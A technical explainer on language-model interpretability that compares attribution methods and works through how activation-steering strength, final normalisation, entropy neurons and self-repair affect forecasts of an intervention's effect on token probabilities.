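TPA works well as a hallucination detector. Lu and colleagues average the shares by part of speech and feed them to a classifier. On hallucinations by Mistral-7B, it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.87, against 0.80 for the best alternative they tested. On those by Llama2-7B, it led by only 0.724 to 0.719. The shares are therefore useful for detecting hallucinations, but a classifier can use any consistent pattern, whatever the pattern means. For example, a large normalisation share on numerals was evidence of hallucination in Llama2-7B but evidence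 against it in Llama2-13B.

### What a share means

Any quantity computed from the residual vector can be divided exactly among layers, because the changes from one layer to the next add up to the total change. The toy model shows that we learn little from the division being exact.

| Layer | Places gained in rank | Points of probability | Log-probability (nats) | Log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
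| 1 | about 17,000 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 4 | about 70 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 45 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 20 | 0.2 | 2 |

Layer 1 accounts for most of the change in rank, but layer 7 accounts for most of the change in probability. The changes in each column would still sum exactly to the total over all eight layers. Only log-odds treat the layers equally here, and only if the other logits stay fixed. If the writes also change competing tokens' logits, each layer's share of the log-odds change also depends on the order in which the writes are added. Each layer's share of a logit difference between two named tokens does not depend on that order, as long as the divisor is fixed.

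Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* about methods that divide a prediction among input features. If the shares add up to the total and combine linearly across models, as in Integrated Gradients, the method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They recommend defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly to test it.

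The methods differ in what they divide and in what one share says about a component.

| Method | Meaning of one share | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Nats that a component writes directly to a logit | The logit or logit difference |
| Log-probability increase | Gain from adding a component to what came before it | The total change for whole layers, roughly for neurons |
| IG-Lens | Rise in lens probability since the last chosen layer | The change in probability from the baseline |
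| TPA | Part of a layer's change in lens probability, split by a fixed rule | The final probability |
| Shapley value | Average gain over every possible order | The total change in any chosen measure |
| *Matryoshka attribution* | None, only a place in an order | – |

The choice between them depends on the question:

- To find what favours "Paris" over "London", use direct logit attribution on the logit difference. Patch the largest contributors to catch erasure and indirect effects.
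- To find neurons that raise "Paris" against all other tokens, use the increase in log-probability, then remove the top neurons together and check that unrelated predictions survive.
- To find where the answer becomes readable, subtract successive logit-lens probabilities, which is all that IG-Lens does, and plot the log-odds next to them.
- To find the smallest set of components that can do a task, use a learned order such as that of *Matryoshka attribution*.
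- To divide a probability without favouring early or late components, estimate Shapley values from random orders. State whether later layers could respond to each change.
- To find out what happens without a component, remove it and run the model.

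## Predicting the effect of an intervention of a chosen strength

Attribution methods explain a prediction that a model has already made, but someone who wants to change a prediction needs to know in advance how far an intervention will move it. In activation steering, a researcher adds a vector, multiplied by a number called the strength, to the residual stream while the model runs. The vector is often the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of text. A researcher can also multiply a component's output by a number greater than one to amplify it, or by zero to remove it.

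### The ideal case

Suppose each unit of intervention strength adds 1.5 nats to one token's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged. The token starts at a probability of 0.1%, which is −6.9 in log-odds.

| Strength | Log-odds | Probability | Points gained since last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% | – |
| 2 | −3.9 | 2.0% | 1.9 |
| 4 | −0.9 | 29% | 27 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 89% | 60 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 99.4% | 10 |
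| 10 | 8.1 | 99.97% | 0.6 |

Each unit of strength adds the same 1.5 nats, but the probability rises sharply only on the steep part of the softmax curve. Someone might therefore wrongly conclude that the vector does nothing if they stop at strength 2, or that it acts like an on/off switch if they try only 2 and 8.

If the starting log-odds are $x_0$ and each unit of strength adds $k$ nats, the token reaches 50% at a strength of $-x_0/k$, which is 4.6 here. On a prompt where the token starts at 0.001%, the same vector brings it to 50% at a strength of 7.7. At strength 6, the token's probability would be 89% on the first prompt and 7.5% on the second, so a strength tuned on one prompt may seem ineffective on another.

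The same arithmetic applies to amplifying a feature, a direction in the activations that seems to represent one concept. If a feature makes "Paris" three times as probable relative to "London", making the feature five times as strong multiplies the relative probability by 3^5, or 243. If the ratio of "Paris" to "London" starts at 1 to 1,000, the feature raises it to 3 to 1,000 at its original strength and to 243 to 1,000 at five times that strength. This may be one reason people find a feature's weak activations harder to interpret than its strong ones. The rule covers only the direct effect on the logits, so it works best for features in the last layers.

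### Tests of the straight line

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether real models behave this way. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, and recorded the probability of the answer ("Yes" or "No") that matched a persona such as a psychopath. They varied the steering strength $m$ and the number $N$ of example answers in the prompt, from 0 to 128, and fitted

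$$\text{log-odds} = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Steering contributes a straight line, the examples contribute a curve that gradually flattens, and the two simply add up.

At steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The formula also predicted how many examples would raise the probability of the matching answer above 50%, with a correlation of 0.97 in the smaller Llama. Since the effects of steering and examples add, a little steering can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to change a model's behaviour.

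These correlations are weaker evidence of predictive accuracy than they look. Of the 33 strengths tested, 21 lay between −1 and 1 at intervals of 0.1, so most of the strengths left out were close to strengths used in the fit. A correlation between probabilities is also insensitive to errors in log-odds near 0% and 100%. Finally, Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 prompts, which can follow a smooth curve even when individual prompts don't.

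The linear relationship also held only for strengths from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Beyond those ranges, the probability of the matching answer drifted back to 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found the same shape in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The log-odds between two matched answers, one with the target trait and one without, rose linearly at small strengths, then bent and went flat. This happened whether they added a vector or scaled up a change to the model's weights. They attribute the bend to strong steering pushing activations out of the region that later layers have learned to handle. A curve based on this idea usually fits with an $R^2$ above 0.95, but it has nine adjustable parameters and could fit many smooth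 S-shapes, so the good fit is only weak evidence for this explanation.

Xu and colleagues also found that the combined probability of the two answers was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength moved away from zero in either direction. If one answer drops from 20% to 4% and the other from 20% to 0.5%, the log-odds between them rise by 2.1 nats, as intended, but the model outputs something else more than 95% of the time.

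#### Words that rise and then fall

Even in the ideal case, a promoted word's probability may not keep rising as the strength increases. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that, for a simplified model, most words related to the target concept gain probability, peak and then decline. Only the words with the largest boost keep gaining probability. The cause is the same rising threshold as in the five-write example, where "London" would peak at a strength of about 2.1 writes.

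The same pattern appeared in real models. The probability of the concept as a whole, which another model judged from generated text, mostly followed an S-curve even as the probabilities of individual words rose and fell. Exceptions included cases where punctuation became the most likely next token and the output degenerated.

An average slope can hide prompts on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) fits a line to the mean logit difference at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and separately counts the samples in which steering lowers the difference. For example, if steering raises the logit difference by 2 nats on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 1 nat on the other 30%, the mean still rises by 1.1 nats.

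### Final normalisation

The logits add up exactly only if the divisor in the final normalisation stays fixed. Adding a vector at right angles to the residual vector and equal to it in length makes the sum $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, and the divisor grows by the same factor. Even if the added vector has no effect on any logit by itself, every logit difference shrinks by that factor, ignoring any learned offset, which the divisor does not affect. A gap of 6 nats becomes 4.2, and with two tokens, the probability of the more likely token falls from 99.8% to 98.6%. If the added vector is three times as long as the residual vector, the gap falls to 1.9 nats and the probability to 87%.

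The same limit applies to a vector that does promote a token. The next table repeats the ideal case with a single competitor. Just before the final normalisation, each unit of strength adds a vector that is perpendicular to the residual vector and a quarter as long.

| Strength | Gap, fixed divisor | Probability | Gap, actual divisor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% | −6.9 | 0.1% |
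| 2 | −3.9 | 2.0% | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| 4 | −0.9 | 29% | −0.6 | 34% |
| 6 | 2.1 | 89% | 1.2 | 76% |
| 8 | 5.1 | 99.4% | 2.3 | 91% |
| 20 | 23.1 | almost 100% | 4.5 | 98.9% |

The actual gap approaches 6 nats but never reaches it. The tokens tie at a strength of 4.6 with or without normalisation, because zero divided by a larger number is still zero. Normalisation can therefore make a forecast of a token's probability inaccurate without affecting a forecast of the strength at which it overtakes the other token.

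Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. As the strength grows, the logits converge to those the model would get by normalising and unembedding the steering vector alone, so the prompt no longer affects them. This may explain why the probabilities in the persona experiment returned to 50%. The matching answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model that ignores the statement matches the persona half the time.

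A steering vector's length has its own effect, so a steering experiment needs a control vector of equal length. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used such controls because its vectors were much larger than the natural changes in the models' activations. In Llama, the vector for the target task had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four others of the same length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. The vector's direction therefore mattered in Llama, though the paper reports that this varies between models.

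### The "strict linearity" theorem in ACE

*ACE*, the method for editing a model's knowledge, comes with a proof that a neuron's contribution to a logit is "strictly additive and independent of other neurons". The proof writes the logit of a token $w$ as

$$z_w = z_{\text{base}} + \sum_i m_i\,(v_i\cdot e_w)$$

where $m_i$ is how strongly neuron $i$ fires, $v_i$ is its output vector, $e_w$ is the token's unembedding vector, and $z_{\text{base}}$ covers the embedding and the attention layers. The formula leaves out the final normalisation, which both of the models in the paper have. By this formula, a neuron whose vector has no effect on any logit contributes nothing, yet such a neuron can shrink a gap of 6 nats to 4.2.

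Restoring the divisor would make the formula correct for one finished run. But the paper also applies it to any set of active neurons, and states that the interactions between them are zero. That would be true only if each $m_i$ stayed the same when other neurons were missing, but a neuron's firing depends on the outputs of earlier layers, and so do the attention outputs inside $z_{\text{base}}$.

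The paper's experiments show this dependence. When the researchers switched off the top 100 "query" neurons in the layers they identified as most important for two-step questions, the number of active "value" neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19.

The appendix then shows that increases in log-probability are additive to first order. This is correct for small changes, where it amounts to the small-change formula, but switching off dozens of neurons is not a small change. This does not undermine the editing results, which come from testing the edited model. On multi-step questions, ACE raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 58%, compared with 21% for the editing method it builds on.

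### Neurons that set confidence

Some neurons act mainly by changing the divisor in the final LayerNorm. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which have unusually large output weights but barely affect the logits directly. In GPT-2 Small, these neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream, which the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Their output lengthens the residual vector, which increases the divisor and shrinks all the logit differences.

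To test this, the researchers fixed one final-layer neuron at a time at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss. They repeated the measurement with the divisor held constant. The two results hardly differed for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons the effect was much smaller with a constant divisor, and in some cases it mostly disappeared. They found such neurons in several model families, up to LLaMA2 7B, where fixing them changed the entropy of the output but rarely the top token.

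Amplifying an entropy neuron multiplies every logit gap by the same factor, so a forecast must give that factor rather than a fixed number of nats per unit. If the normalization divisor rises by 20%, a gap of 6 nats shrinks by 1 nat, while a gap of 1 nat shrinks by 0.17.

Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency" neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text. Amplifying such a neuron changes the logit gap between a common word such as "the" and a rarer one such as "Paris", even if the experiment concerns neither word.

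### Later layers that compensate

When someone removes a component, later layers may partly compensate. In one example, *The Hydra Effect* replaced the output of attention layer 18 with that layer's output on other prompts. Attention layer 20 then added more to the answer's logit, and later MLPs lowered it less.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures this compensation for individual attention heads on ordinary text. It defines compensation as the difference between the actual change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed and the change expected from the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 nats and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the compensation is 0.3.

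Many heads in later layers showed some compensation on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. A fixed discount, such as assuming the model always replaces 70% of the lost contribution, would therefore fail on individual prompts.

Part of the compensation needs no response from later layers. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, $z$ is the token's logit (measured from the average logit) and $\Delta c$ is the change in the head's direct contribution, the logit changes by

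$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta c$$

Removing a head usually shortens the residual vector, so $S/S'$ is above 1, which scales up what remains of each logit. If a logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio is 1.02, the new logit is $(15 - 0.5) \times 1.02 = 14.79$. The logit falls by 0.21, less than half of what the head contributed.

Rushing and Nanda estimate the normalisation's share at around 30%, but they describe this as a share of the head's direct contribution in one place and of the compensation in another. They treat the figure as a rough indication. Raising a token's logit relative to the average also doesn't guarantee it a higher probability, since widening all the gaps between logits mainly raises the probability of the top-ranked token.

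The rest comes from components that respond to the removal. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the final MLP replaced at least 10% of one head's lost contribution in more than 40% of cases. In the name-completion task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two that normally lower the right answer's logit. They lower it less when the heads that copy the right name are missing, because there is less copying to suppress.

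An intervention's effect can stay proportional to its strength even when later components compensate for it. If a later component always cancels 70% of what an earlier one adds, then amplifying the earlier one has 30% of its direct effect at every strength, and a test at low strength will reveal the lower slope. Rushing and Nanda found a head in GPT-2 Medium that behaves somewhat like this. When they added its output back into its own input, its contribution fell in proportion to the amount they added. A component that responds only above some strength is harder to predict, because no test below that strength can detect its response.

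### Making and testing a forecast

There is little evidence that a suitable strength can be chosen from the vector alone. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) examined 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how well steering worked and how far apart the two sets of activations were. A more promising check is to multiply the vector by the unembedding and see which tokens score highest. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering was stronger for concepts that the model's last steps could already decode from the chosen layer. However, it measures success by the gain in probability, which also depends on each token's starting probability.

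The check with the unembedding predicts only the direct effect. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the researchers added a vector at one layer and subtracted it again later. Part of the effect survived if they subtracted it late enough, so the layers in between must have responded to it. A forecast therefore needs a few runs of the model:

1. Run the model without the intervention. Save all the logits, the token's log-odds and the divisor in the final normalisation.
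2. Run it at two small strengths, one twice the other. To forecast the removal of a component, replace 10% and then 20% of its output with its average.
3. Divide each change in log-odds by the strength. If the two slopes agree, extend the line to full strength and convert the result to a probability.
4. Do the same for the logit of every token in the vocabulary, then apply softmax to the forecast logits. List the top ten tokens in the forecast, including any that rank low now.
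5. Repeat the test on several prompts, and count how many move the wrong way.
6. Write down the forecast, run the model at full strength and compare the two in log-odds.

Step 3 needs more care than it seems to, because slopes that nearly match at low strengths can still lead to a large error at higher ones. In the table with the changing divisor, strengths of 1 and 2 give slopes of 1.66 and 1.71 nats per unit, a difference of only 3%. Extending the line to strength 8 gives a probability of 99.9%, but the actual probability is 91%, an error of about 4.5 nats in log-odds.

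The saved divisors can correct this. Multiplying the gap between the two tokens by the divisor at each strength, with the starting divisor set to 1, recovers the exact slope of 1.5. If the vector is added just before the final normalisation, the square of the divisor is a quadratic function of strength, so the three runs are enough to forecast the divisor too. At strength 8, the corrected gap is 5.1 and the divisor is 2.24, which gives the correct forecast of 91%. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, the correction is only approximate, because the layers after it also respond.

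Step 4 guards against competitors whose probabilities are too low to notice in the small tests. Suppose that in the ideal case, where a token at 0.1% gains 1.5 nats per unit of strength, a competitor starts at 0.0001% and gains 2.5. At strength 2, the competitor has a probability of about 0.01%, and the promoted token's probability still matches the prediction. At strength 8, the competitor has 75% and the promoted token has 25%, instead of the 99.4% predicted from its slope alone.

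If the forecast fails, the pattern of errors helps to find the cause.

| Result at full strength | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| All gaps are smaller than forecast by the same factor | The divisor grew | Repeat the forecast with the measured divisor |
| One competitor's logit is far above its forecast | A later layer responded to the vector | Hold later layers at their original outputs |
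| Removing a component has much less effect than its direct contribution | Compensation | Remove it again with the divisor fixed, then with later layers fixed |
| A control vector of equal length has a similar effect | The size of the change, not its direction | Use a smaller strength |
| The output is nearly the same for every prompt | The vector has swamped the prompt | Use a smaller strength |

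Rushing and Nanda recommend against removing a component by replacing its output with zeros, which changes the length of the residual vector more than other replacements do. If the cause of a failed forecast is still unclear, running the model with the intervention at half strength shows whether the effect had already departed from a straight line by that point or did so only at greater strengths.
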